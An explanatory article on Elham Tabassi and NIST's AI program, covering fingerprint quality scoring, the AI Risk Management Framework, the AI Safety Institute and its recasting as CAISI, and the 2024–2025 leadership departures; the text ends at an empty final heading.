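# Elham Tabassi and the leaders of NIST's AI program

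## NIST, its Information Technology Laboratory and the start of its AI program

Elham Tabassi is an electrical engineer who spent more than 25 years at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and led its work on artificial intelligence from about 2018. She was the lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, published in January 2023, and later became the agency's chief AI advisor. She worked under the heads of the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), where the AI program developed, and NIST's director, who from 2022 was Laurie Locascio. None of them could order an AI company to do anything, which explains much of what they built.

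### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. In late 2024 it had 3,400 employees and about as many guest researchers, students and postdocs, according to the Bloomberg Government article *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (Basu, 2024). Its staff have set national standards for weights and measures, created a standard for DNA profiling and examined steel from the World Trade Center to learn why the towers failed. NIST is a nonregulatory agency, so it doesn't write binding rules for industry, license products or issue fines.

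NIST's role is to measure, test and bring people together to reach agreements. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes two forms of agreement that outsiders often confuse. A guideline is advice for private companies that NIST or another agency writes and publishes itself. A standard, in the strict sense, is a document that interested parties establish by consensus, often in an international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where NIST's engineers work alongside those of companies and other governments. Both are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a purchasing contract requires people to follow them. NIST has more authority within government, since ITL also writes cybersecurity standards that federal agencies must meet.

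### Who ran it, up to the end of 2024

The director of NIST reports to the Secretary of Commerce and also serves as Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology. The president nominates the director, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The director's principal deputy, the associate director for laboratory programs, oversees NIST's six research laboratories, including the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL). In 2024, ITL had more than 600 staff and guest researchers working on computer science, mathematics, statistics, cybersecurity and privacy.

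Walter Copan was director in 2019, when the White House gave NIST its first big AI assignment. By July 2021, James Olthoff was performing the director's duties without holding the title. President Biden then nominated Locascio. The Senate confirmed her on April 7, 2022, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo swore her in twelve days later. According to NIST, she had worked at the agency for 31 years, starting as a research biomedical engineer and rising to lead the Material Measurement Laboratory and serve as acting associate director for laboratory programs. She had then left to become vice president for research at the University of Maryland's College Park and Baltimore campuses. Her training was in chemistry, bioengineering and toxicology.

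Charles Romine, an applied mathematician, directed ITL for most of this period. He worked on supercomputer algorithms at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for 15 years, then spent five years in the White House science office before joining NIST in 2009. He became director of ITL in November 2011 and held the post until 2023, when, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Charles Romine*, he was promoted to associate director for laboratory programs. His deputy, James St. Pierre, became acting head. An undated NIST organization chart from that interval shows St. Pierre at the top and Tabassi as associate director for emerging technologies.

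In March 2024 NIST named Kevin Stine the permanent director of ITL. Stine had been the first chief information security officer of the Food and Drug Administration before joining NIST in 2006. From 2015 he ran the ITL division responsible for the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to organize their defenses. The AI program was thus overseen by a mathematician and then by a cybersecurity manager, in an agency headed by a bioengineer, while Tabassi was the AI specialist.

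### What counts as a measurement: the fingerprint score

Tabassi studied at Sharif University of Technology in Iran and at Santa Clara University in California, and started at NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist. Her early field was biometrics, the recognition of people by their physical features. The work she became known for in that field shows what NIST means by measuring something.

The problem was smudged, faint or partial fingerprints. After the September 2001 attacks, the government began to fingerprint foreign visitors on a large scale, and NIST's tests showed that the accuracy of every matching system varied widely, partly with image quality. But nobody had a good definition of quality. Earlier researchers had mostly judged their quality measures by whether the prints that scored well looked clear. NIST's test archive held about 68 million fingerprints, far too many to inspect that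 way, and a print's appearance was only an indirect measure of what users cared about.

In a 2004 report, Tabassi, Wilson and Watson (2004), in *Fingerprint Image Quality*, proposed a different definition. The quality of a print is a prediction, made before any matching, of how well matching software will do with it. To make that exact they needed a number for "how well." A matcher compares two prints and returns a similarity score. Compare a print with another print of the same finger and the result is its match score; compare it with the prints of many other people and the results are its non-match scores. They combined these as follows:

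normalized match score = (match score − mean of the non-match scores) ÷ standard deviation of the non-match scores

If a print scores 120 against another print of the same finger, while strangers' prints average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, its normalized score is 10 and it is easy to match. A print with a normalized score near 1 is hard to tell from a stranger's. This score is available only after matching, when it is too late to take a better print, so the algorithm must estimate it from the image alone. It does so in four steps.

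1. Software divides a grayscale image, scanned at 500 pixels per inch, into small blocks. It flags blocks where contrast is low, where the ridges have no clear direction or where they curve sharply, and grades each block from 0 to 4 (very good).
2. It locates the minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and gives each a reliability between 0.01 and 0.99.
3. It boils all this down to 11 numbers: the size of the usable area, the count of minutiae, the counts above five levels of reliability, and the share of the usable area in each of the four grades.
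4. A small neural network turns the 11 numbers into a score from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), where each score stands for a range of normalized match scores.

Two sample prints in the report show why the third step needs so many numbers. The software found 57 minutiae in the good print, 28 of them with a reliability of 0.9 or higher. It found 182 in the bad print, all with a reliability below 0.5. Counting minutiae alone would have ranked the bad print higher. No single number predicted matching well, and the best correlation with the normalized score was 0.39. Ordinary regression on all the numbers did little better, so the team stopped trying to predict an exact value and used five classes instead.

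A low match score means that at least one of the two prints is bad, but the team could not tell which from the score alone. They therefore trained the network twice, first treating both prints alike, then using its predictions from the first round to disregard the better print of each unequal pair. They also trained only on prints that three matchers had put in the same class, so that the score would not just reflect one company's product.

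They then tested the result on all 280 combinations of 14 matchers and 20 sets of prints. The table gives the results for right index fingerprints taken at US border posts. Each matcher's threshold was fixed so that it wrongly accepted about 1 percent of strangers overall. "True accepts" are the cases where the matcher recognized the right person.

| Quality score | Cogent Systems matcher: true accepts | False accepts | NIST's own matcher: true accepts | False accepts |
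|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (excellent) | 99.7% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 (very good) | 99.4% | 0.8% | 97.2% | 1.4% |
| 3 (good) | 99.3% | 1.3% | 91.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 (fair) | 95.0% | 2.2% | 71.4% | 0.4% |
| 5 (poor) | 92.6% | 4.8% | 43.5% | 0.2% |

True accepts fell as quality fell for all the matchers, including those not used in training. A poor print made false accepts much more likely with the Cogent system but less likely with NIST's, and five of the 14 matchers showed no clear pattern. The score is therefore a good general predictor of false rejects, but how it relates to false accepts depends on the product. Only about 4 percent of these prints scored 4 or 5, so retaking the bad ones takes little work.

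*NFIQ 2* (Tabassi, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) describes the successor, which scores images from 0 to 100 and came out of a collaboration with two German government agencies. The report uses ISO's vocabulary to explain the idea behind the first version. "Character" is the quality of the finger itself, "fidelity" is how accurately the image reproduces it, and "utility", which the software scores, is how much the image helps recognition. A sharp picture of a badly scarred finger can have high fidelity but low utility. According to the report, the score is valid for plain impressions at 500 dots per inch from optical scanners or inked cards, and NIST advises against using it on anything else.

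NIST did not require anyone to use any of this. But the US border program, the federal employee identity card program, the European visa system, Interpol and India's national identity authority all came to require their operators to measure fingerprint quality, and ISO adopted the software's features into an international standard. When Tabassi turned to AI, she already knew how a voluntary measure could become part of other organizations' rules.

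### The AI program, and when it began

NIST had done work related to AI for decades. Its collection of handwritten characters was the source of MNIST, the set of digits on which a generation of researchers tested neural networks. The engineers who built IBM's Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had tested an earlier question-answering system on NIST's evaluation data. In *NIST and Artificial Intelligence*, Olthoff (2018) told NIST's outside advisory committee that by the middle of 2018 the laboratories had 52 projects involving machine learning or AI, 21 of them in ITL.

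In *Fundamental and Applied Research and Standards for AI (FARSAI)*, presented at the same meeting, Romine (2018) described a program to bring this work together. In the short term, NIST would train its own scientists in machine learning, bring in visiting fellows and buy computing power. The long-term aim, which Romine's slides marked as coming soon, was to "measure and enhance the security and trustworthiness of AI systems." NIST's *AI Research* (2020) dates the program, by then called FARSAIT, with a T for "technologies," to fiscal year 2018, which ran from October 2017 to September 2018.

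When NIST was choosing the direction of its AI program, governments and companies were publishing lists of principles, saying that AI should be fair, transparent and accountable. Tabassi told TIME in 2023 that NIST made the choice through a "competitive process," and that she proposed going "from principles to practice" by working out the building blocks of each principle. This is the same as the fingerprint argument, but applied to "trustworthy" instead of "quality." The account is her own, but Nextgov/FCW's *Federal 100* (2021), an award for federal technology staff, also honored her for mapping NIST's path on measuring trustworthy AI. She was acting chief of staff of ITL by May 2019, according to the agenda of NIST's *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards Workshop* (2019), and a year later she was chief of staff.

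NIST's AI program dates from 2018, but the name "AI Innovation Lab" came about six years later. *Elham Tabassi*, her profile at Brookings, the think tank she later joined, credits her with creating NIST's "AI Innovation Lab" in 2018, and Basu gives the same year. NIST's documents from the period do not support the name. Romine did mention building "an AI lab" in 2018, but he meant a set of graphics processors for running neural networks. In June 2023 Tabassi still called the effort the "NIST AI Program" in her *VCAT Briefing* (2023) to the advisory committee, and that October, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), her testimony to a House committee, she introduced herself as the lead for "trustworthy and responsible" AI. The new name is on the title slide of her *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), from June of that year, and a September fact sheet from NIST (2024) describes the lab as a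 unit within ITL that runs the risk framework, AI standards work and evaluations.

### The standards plan and the mandate from Congress

The first outside push came from President Trump, whose executive order of February 11, 2019, gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for how federal agencies should take part in setting technical standards for AI. Romine (2019), in *NIST AI Activities*, described a public request for comments in May, a workshop with 217 attendees at the end of that month, and a draft for public review in July. NIST issued the plan on August 9, one day before the deadline.

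The plan asked agencies to coordinate better on AI standards, fund research into how standards could incorporate trustworthiness, work with companies and engage abroad. These requests are mild, and the plan matters more for its explanation of why agencies need standards. NIST (2019) listed buying products that meet them and developing policies, "including regulatory policies where needed." Voluntary standards usually become requirements in these two ways.

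Under the plan, a White House subcommittee also created the post of US Government AI Standards Coordinator and chose Tabassi for it, according to NIST's *A Report to Congress*. A working group of agencies followed in April 2021. She sent the agencies a questionnaire, and nearly all of them replied that AI was relevant to their work. Their direct participation in writing AI standards was minimal, however, in some cases because they lacked the resources. As coordinator, she could gather the agencies' needs and share plans, but each agency decided how many people to send to standards work.

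Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, a military spending law that also included a large package on AI. In Section 5301, it amended NIST's founding statute and directed the agency to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and ways to test training data for bias, and to develop a voluntary risk management framework with public and private partners. The mandate fitted research on AI security and bias that Tabassi's team had already begun. It is harder to tell how far lawmakers took the idea from NIST's staff.

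Congress required the framework to offer methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks. The framework also had to establish common definitions for explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias and several other properties, across all sectors of the economy. When Tabassi worked on fingerprints, she could check her score against whether the matcher recognized the right person. Almost nothing on Congress's list had such a test, and in 2023 Locascio still described the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems as "limited."

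## How Tabassi's team built the AI Risk Management Framework, and what became of it

### Eighteen months of drafts

Tabassi's team started by asking outsiders what the framework should contain. On July 29, 2021, NIST (2021) published a request for information in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and later extended the deadline for replies to September 15. Tabassi said that August that each draft would build on the replies, and that taking part could make organizations more likely to adopt the framework, according to Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021). NIST had good reason to involve future users early because it could not require anyone to use the framework.

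NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists the steps that followed. The team held a workshop in October 2021, published a concept paper that December, and issued a first draft in time for a second workshop in March 2022. A second draft and a third workshop came later that year. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, a few weeks after the date Tabassi had first suggested.

On the day of the release, NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts, from more than 240 organizations. A few weeks later, Tabassi put the total at more than 600, which may include replies to the original request. She gave that figure in Pozza and Scott's *AI Risk Management* (2023), a podcast interview by two lawyers at the firm Wiley and the fullest record of her reasoning. The contributors included psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and lawyers as well as computer scientists and statisticians.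 By her account, civil society groups pressed for audits and openness, developers wanted to protect their intellectual property, and NIST's staff made the final decisions on the text.

NIST's suggested citation names Tabassi (2023) as the only author. It is hard to tell which passages were her own idea, but she explained several of the team's choices. They copied the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework because companies had received it well. They defined "AI system" but left "AI" undefined because its meaning had kept changing for about 65 years. They also reduced a long list of possible characteristics of trustworthy AI to seven. She pointed to work at the University of California, Berkeley, that collected about 120 proposed characteristics and sorted them under NIST's seven.

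### What NIST means by trustworthy

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) applies to any machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This definition covers ChatGPT, which OpenAI released while the team was finishing the text. The table gives the seven characteristics in simplified form.

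| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and it keeps doing so under the expected conditions |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorized users, and it withstands unexpected events or fails gracefully |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results |
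| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means in context |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users look for harmful bias and discrimination and deal with them |

Validity and reliability come first because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy, however private or transparent it is. The other characteristics can conflict. When data are scarce, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can affect fairness. NIST wrote that measurement can reveal such a trade-off but cannot settle it, because that depends on people's values. The last characteristic is worded deliberately. Tabassi told Pozza and Scott that some bias is intended, as when car insurers charge drivers of different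 ages different prices.

NIST calls AI systems "socio-technical," meaning that their risks come partly from the software and partly from the people and institutions around it. In hiring, for example, a model may learn from unrepresentative data (computational bias), a company's long-standing practices may favor some applicants over others (systemic bias), and a manager may trust the model's score too readily (human-cognitive bias). Better data would help only with the first problem. The explanation a system should give also depends on who receives it. Tabassi's example was a program that looks for tumors in brain scans, where the patient, the technician and the physician each need a different account of the result.

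The framework defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Risk tolerance is how much risk an organization will bear to reach its goals, and NIST does not set a level for it. Tabassi argued that the same technology can carry very different risks, as when one program uses a person's voice to operate a home assistant and another uses it for medical diagnosis. The acceptable level of risk therefore depends on the use and on the organization.

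NIST set one general limit. If an AI system is already causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, its makers and users should safely halt work on it until they can control the danger. But NIST gave no number for "severe" or "catastrophic," and it conceded that the framework may not yet be usable where people can't work out what level of risk is tolerable.

### The four functions, applied to a hiring tool

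The second half of the document lists 72 outcomes organizations should aim for, grouped under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers what a system is for and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the decisions that follow. Organizations can choose among the outcomes and work through them in almost any order, although NIST expects most to begin with Govern and repeat the other three functions throughout a system's life. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome.

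Suppose, for example, that a company uses an AI tool to screen job applications, and the tool selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women. The selection rate for women divided by the rate for men is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6.

Under Govern, the company finds out which employment laws apply, makes its executives responsible for the risks and decides how much scrutiny such a tool needs. Under Map, it records the tool's purpose, the people it could harm, and how likely and serious the harm would be. It also records how much risk it will accept, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

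Under Measure, the company checks whether the tool picks people who can do the job, evaluates it for fairness and bias, and documents the ratio of 0.6. NIST also calls for measures of uncertainty. With only 100 applicants in each group, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.36 to 1.0. The data therefore fit anything from a very large disparity to almost none, so the company should test the tool on more applicants. It should also give applicants a way to appeal and involve assessors who did not build the tool.

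Under Manage, the company decides whether to go ahead. It can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the risk, and it documents whatever risk remains. A company that had set a minimum ratio of 0.8 would fix or withdraw the tool, while one that had set 0.5 could keep it. Both would have a number, a decision and a record. Nothing in the framework makes either decision wrong, though employment law might, and the company should know that from its work under Govern.

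### How Tabassi defended it

On October 18, 2023, Tabassi made the case for the framework to two subcommittees of the House science committee. She argued that NIST's open process produces guidance that people use because they trust it and find it usable. International experts had taken part, which made other countries more likely to adopt a similar approach. She had also told Pozza and Scott that a flexible framework leaves room for innovation and suits organizations with few resources. Besides, Congress had asked for a voluntary framework.

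She put measurement first because "if you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it." This meant agreeing on terms, then developing metrics and methods, then building test beds and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems). She cited NIST's Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of tests for search software, to the House as a precedent. A 2010 NIST study had estimated that without the conference, Americans would have spent 3.5 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009.

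But she also said in the Wiley interview that characteristics such as privacy, safety and bias involve human judgment and cannot be reduced to a single number. The two positions are compatible if people treat measurements as evidence to weigh.

Tabassi acknowledged that NIST's research was a "small" part of what testing trustworthy AI would require. She told the House that accuracy alone does not show whether an organization should deploy a system, because the tolerance for error falls as the possible harm grows. Most work on bias dealt with data and algorithms and overlooked institutions and human behavior. In the interview, she added that generative AI would be especially hard to assess. People can interpret a simple statistical model directly, but not a deep neural network, and generative systems are harder still. NIST had also not yet measured whether the framework worked, and it needed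 to hear from the people using it to do so.

### The main criticisms

Nobody enforces the framework, which is one obvious weakness. A company can say it follows the framework while choosing the easiest of the 72 outcomes, and NIST will not inspect its work. NIST wrote in the document that using the framework will not, on its own, change an organization's culture or give it the right incentives. Because it lacks the power to enforce anything, NIST leaves the gap for lawmakers, regulators and buyers to fill. Certification by outside bodies is another possible answer, which Tabassi took up after leaving government.

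The lack of thresholds is harder to defend. Tabassi's argument about context is a good reason not to set one fairness ratio for every AI system, but a weaker reason not to set one for a particular use, such as screening job applications in the United States. Such detail could go in the framework's "profiles," which adapt its 72 outcomes to one setting. NIST gave hiring as an example, and Tabassi invited outsiders to help write the profiles. But NIST prescribed no template, so even a hiring profile doesn't have to include a numerical threshold.

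A deeper criticism is that technical language can hide political decisions. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue this about AI evaluation in general in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They note that standards get their authority from a process in which experts reach a consensus. When companies and officials describe AI evaluations in the language of standards, the evaluations gain that authority without going through the process. Decisions then move from regulators and specialists in fields such as civil rights to AI experts, many of whom work for the companies that sell the systems. One example they give is GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam, which made headlines even though passing an exam is different from practicing law.

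In the hiring example, 0.6 is a technical result, but whether it is acceptable is a question about discrimination. NIST acknowledged this. It called trustworthiness "a social concept," warned that people can game or oversimplify metrics, and said that human judgment should set the thresholds. It also advised consulting the communities that a system affects. But the organization that wants to use the tool makes the final choice, so the criticism applies more to who makes the decision than to how NIST described it.

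### Who uses it, and whether it helps

Most of the evidence on adoption consists of endorsements. When NIST released the framework, it published statements from organizations that had committed to using or promoting it, and Tabassi told the House that public and private bodies in the United States and abroad were adopting it. In 2025 IBM urged the White House to keep using the framework to align allies' AI policies with those of the United States. NIST quoted that advice in Schlenoff's keynote slides for a 2026 summit of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private nonprofit that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. The slides also mention plans for more guidance to help federal agencies apply the framework. This evidence shows that the framework is well known and has influential supporters, but not how many organizations use it, which outcomes they pursue,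 or whether their AI systems are better as a result.

NIST promised in 2023 to develop ways of evaluating the framework's effectiveness. The nearest thing to a method is in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), which concerns AI standards more broadly. Lane wrote the report for NIST as an outside expert, and it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views. She found no formal or shared way to measure how developing standards affects innovation and trust. Research on standards in general was sparse and mostly descriptive, and for new technologies such as AI it was even scarcer or did not exist.

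She proposes setting out in advance how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits, then comparing the results with what would have happened without it. Suppose companies that adopt a standard cut their rate of wrongful rejections from 10 percent to 6 percent in a year. The standard would appear to have cut the rate by 4 points. But if the rate at similar companies without the standard fell from 10 percent to 7 percent over the same year, the standard accounts for only 1 point.

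Even that result could be misleading because adoption is voluntary, and companies that choose to adopt a standard may already be more careful than the rest and might have improved faster without it. Evaluators would also have to make sure they are measuring the right thing, and Lane notes that errors in hiring software may involve human factors specific to hiring. Her report concerns standards that formal bodies set by consensus, but the same difficulties apply to a voluntary NIST guide. She also told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, that asking for standards will produce plenty of them, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted." Her report offers a plan for future studies but no results.

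### The Generative AI Profile and the unfinished revision

NIST's first major addition to the framework dealt with generative AI. In June 2023 it set up a public working group, which soon had about 1,000 participants, to help write a profile for systems that produce text, images and other content. President Biden's executive order on AI made this work a formal assignment that October, and NIST (2024) released a draft for comment the following spring. The final Generative AI Profile, published on July 26, 2024, helps organizations identify the risks particular to generative AI and suggests actions to manage them. Like the framework, it is voluntary. Tabassi continued to promote the framework that autumn, discussing it and the executive order in *The path towards trustworthy AI* (2024), an episode of the podcast Practical AI.

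The Trump administration had already changed NIST's AI mission. Its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, then directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to *White House unveils AI Action Plan* by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

One category under Govern in version 1.0 covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and other passages recommend demographically diverse teams. The words "misinformation" and "climate" do not appear. The closest match for "climate" is an outcome under Measure about the environmental impact of training AI models. Removing these passages would not in itself remove the fairness test from the hiring example. But NIST's explanation of fairness refers to "equity," so the effect on that test would depend on how broadly the editors read their instructions.

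In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks under the plan. In August, a notice on the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) described a revised version as "in progress." There is no sign that NIST had published one by early December, so Version 1.0 remains the current text. NIST had planned a formal review with public input by 2028, whatever the outcome of this revision.

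Meanwhile, NIST staff continue to build on the existing version of the framework. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, and asked for comments by October 6. The draft follows up on the framework's call for testing and evaluation, work that Tabassi had told Congress was only beginning.

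## The AI Safety Institute, the departures from December 2024, and the successors

### A second home for AI at NIST

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, gave NIST many AI assignments, most due within nine months. Besides the Generative AI Profile, the agency had to produce guidance on secure software, guidelines for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), a report on authenticating synthetic content and a plan for promoting AI standards abroad. In November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the government would also create a US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it placed inside NIST. In February 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser at the White House, became the institute's director and Tabassi its chief technology officer.

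Tabassi kept her other work. In May 2024, *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (Haddad, 2024), a podcast recorded at a Washington technology fair, introduced her as both NIST's chief AI advisor and the institute's technology chief. Slides from June 11 show a division of work, with Tabassi presenting the AI Innovation Lab as chief AI advisor and Kelly presenting the institute. Kelly planned to start by building a new government capability to test frontier models, the most advanced ones, directly. She wanted to look first at abilities that could threaten national security and to share the results with the developers.

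The institute's work overlapped with that of ITL's older AI program. Tabassi and Kelly both presented the institute's consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and civil society organizations, and both had work under way on synthetic content. But the institute did not replace the older program, so a later administration could remake the institute without changing the lab.

### What Tabassi said about the work and its resources

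The team was small for such a list. In *Small Federal Agency Crafts Standards For Making AI Safe, Secure, Trustworthy*, a January 2024 Associated Press interview with Bajak, Tabassi said it had "more than a dozen people" and was growing. She confirmed that she had called the July deadline "almost impossible," but added that her staff were not starting from scratch, since the public working group on generative AI had begun in June 2023. Asked whether NIST's $1.6 billion budget would grow to match its new role, she said only that Congress writes the checks.

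By May, NIST had released four drafts for public comment, and Tabassi told Haddad that the final versions would be on time. She said her team was limited by its size and the hours in a day, and only its size could change. Public comments and the consortium allowed the team to use other people's work. She also admitted that AI was changing "much faster than any evaluation standard work or even policy can keep up with." She planned to respond by publishing imperfect guidance, learning from it and revising it.

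She rejected the idea that safety work slows innovation, citing NIST's first tests of face recognition, in which the algorithms failed when a person was not looking straight at the camera. Once the tests had measured that failure, developers worked on it and solved it. NIST's GenAI challenge, which she had announced that spring, applied the same idea to synthetic text. Some entrants submit programs that write text, and others submit programs that try to tell machine writing from human writing. NIST then runs the best detectors on the output of the best generators, which exposes weaknesses in both.

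Tabassi was careful to state the limits of NIST's role. When an audience member asked what the agency could do about foreign AI-made images in the 2024 election, she replied that NIST could study ways of recording where content came from. She added that its work did not extend to misinformation, and that a record of origin would not by itself make content trustworthy. Bajak had earlier asked her whether NIST would decide which models the government red-teamed. She said NIST would run some evaluations, as it had for face recognition, but would not assign the red-teaming.

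In that answer, Tabassi had described an agency that develops tests and runs some of them. Kelly's plan five months later went further. She was building a team, drawn partly from the staff of AI companies, to examine particular commercial models before their public release. The companies would take part voluntarily, so NIST remained a nonregulatory agency, but an unfavorable result could still matter a great deal to a company about to release a product.

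### Would testing models politicize NIST?

In December 2023, before the institute had a director, members of the House science committee said in a letter that they had learned NIST intended to award grants through it, which suggested a lack of transparency. Tabassi told Bajak that NIST was considering a competitive process for cooperative research. She thought NIST's scientific independence was safe because its staff were "the ultimate authors," however many outsiders contributed to its publications.

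In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, published that August, McBride (2024) argued more broadly that NIST's influence depends on its reputation for neutrality. McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned that judging specific AI systems would give companies and political groups a reason to push the agency for the results they want. He wanted NIST to concentrate on evaluation methods and tools. He did not want to abolish the AI Safety Institute, and thought NIST was probably a good home for it.

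McBride pointed to a report by the technology site VentureBeat as evidence that the trouble had begun. According to its anonymous sources, NIST staff had threatened to resign in March 2024 over the choice of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and some of whose members regard AI as a threat to human survival. The report is thin evidence because its sources are unnamed and it does not establish how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

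McBride's argument does not depend on that episode. An obvious reply to the argument is that NIST had tested commercial products, including fingerprint matchers, for decades without losing its reputation. But testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon takes more judgment than checking whether a matcher was right about a print. Testers have to decide which tasks can stand in for making a weapon and how much help is too much, which leaves more room for pressure and for suspicion of it.

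Kelly's institute went ahead. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal.

### Who left, and when

The first departure, Laurie Locascio's, was arranged before the presidential election. On October 8, 2024, four weeks before the vote, ANSI's *Dr. Laurie E. Locascio Named President and CEO* (2024) announced that ANSI's board had elected her the previous day to succeed Joe Bhatia, who was retiring after nearly two decades. Locascio said she had worked with ANSI throughout her career. She left NIST on December 28, according to NIST (2025), and Romine became acting director.

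Brookings (2025) announced on January 30, 2025, ten days after President Trump took office, that Tabassi would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative from March 10. She said she moved for the chance to combine her technical expertise with "strategic foresight" in research and policy. She did not offer a political explanation, though the timing invites one.

Kelly announced on LinkedIn in early February that she was leaving, a year after her appointment. By then Trump had revoked the executive order behind much of the institute's work, and his plans for the institute were unclear. Kelly wrote that she was confident the institute's future was "bright" and that its mission remained vital. In about six weeks, NIST had lost its director and the head of its AI institute, and Tabassi, its chief AI advisor, was working out her notice. All three announced their own departures,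 and two had new jobs to go to.

Separately, Axios reported later in February that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdocs and more than half the staff of its semiconductor program. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted." The figure came from unnamed sources and counted expected dismissals rather than actual ones.

Some of the losses in ITL are better documented. Matthew Scholl, chief of its Computer Security Division, left during the administration's downsizing, as did two of his group leaders, Tim Hall and David Ferraiolo, and about ten others in the division. Geller, in *NIST loses key cyber experts in standards and research*, attributed the names to two people familiar with the matter and noted concern about the effect on NIST's AI work. The downsizing across government included offers of paid early departure as well as dismissals, so they may have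 left voluntarily.

By June 10, 2025, other people held both of the senior posts that Romine had occupied. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a set of slides for NIST's outside advisory committee, lists Craig Burkhardt as acting director and S. Shyam Sunder as associate director for laboratory programs. It also lists six other new office holders, all of them acting, including the chief financial officer, the chief counsel and the head of the Standards Coordination Office. The changes did not include the directorship of ITL, which Stine had held since the previous year.

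### "Back to basics"

Burkhardt also announced in the slides that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was turning the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay within NIST, work with ITL's AI programs and be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the thinking the next month, a day after the White House published its AI Action Plan. He said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He objected in particular to tests for "x-risk," or existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He argued that NIST should go "back to basics" and work on standards and metrology, the science of measurement.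 Once NIST had established what a good evaluation looks like, he said, companies could run as many as they liked, and each industry could develop its own.

Much of this resembles McBride's advice and what Tabassi told Congress in 2023, when she put agreed terms and methods ahead of benchmarks. Kratsios had a fair point that test results mean little if every tester uses a different method. But NIST has usually learned how to measure something by testing real products, as Tabassi's team did with fingerprints. If it left all the testing to industry, it would have much less to base its standards on.

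The administration did not adopt his position in full, either. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reported that the tasks Lutnick gave CAISI included voluntary agreements with AI developers. The Action Plan also called for evaluations related to national security. The table compares Kelly's June 2024 plan with the center's current mission, which is taken from NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI took the name CAISSI in 2026.

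| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Frontier models, starting with abilities that could threaten national security | US and foreign models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Terms for companies | Voluntary, with feedback to developers | Voluntary |
| Research and guidance | How models work inside, ways to reduce risk, safety and security | Mainly security and methods of evaluation |
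| Work abroad | A network of safety institutes with shared guidance and aligned tests | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, and US dominance of standards |

The biggest change is in the last row. Kelly had already put national security first in testing, and the main addition there is scrutiny of foreign models, including a search for hidden backdoors.

### Did the testing stop?

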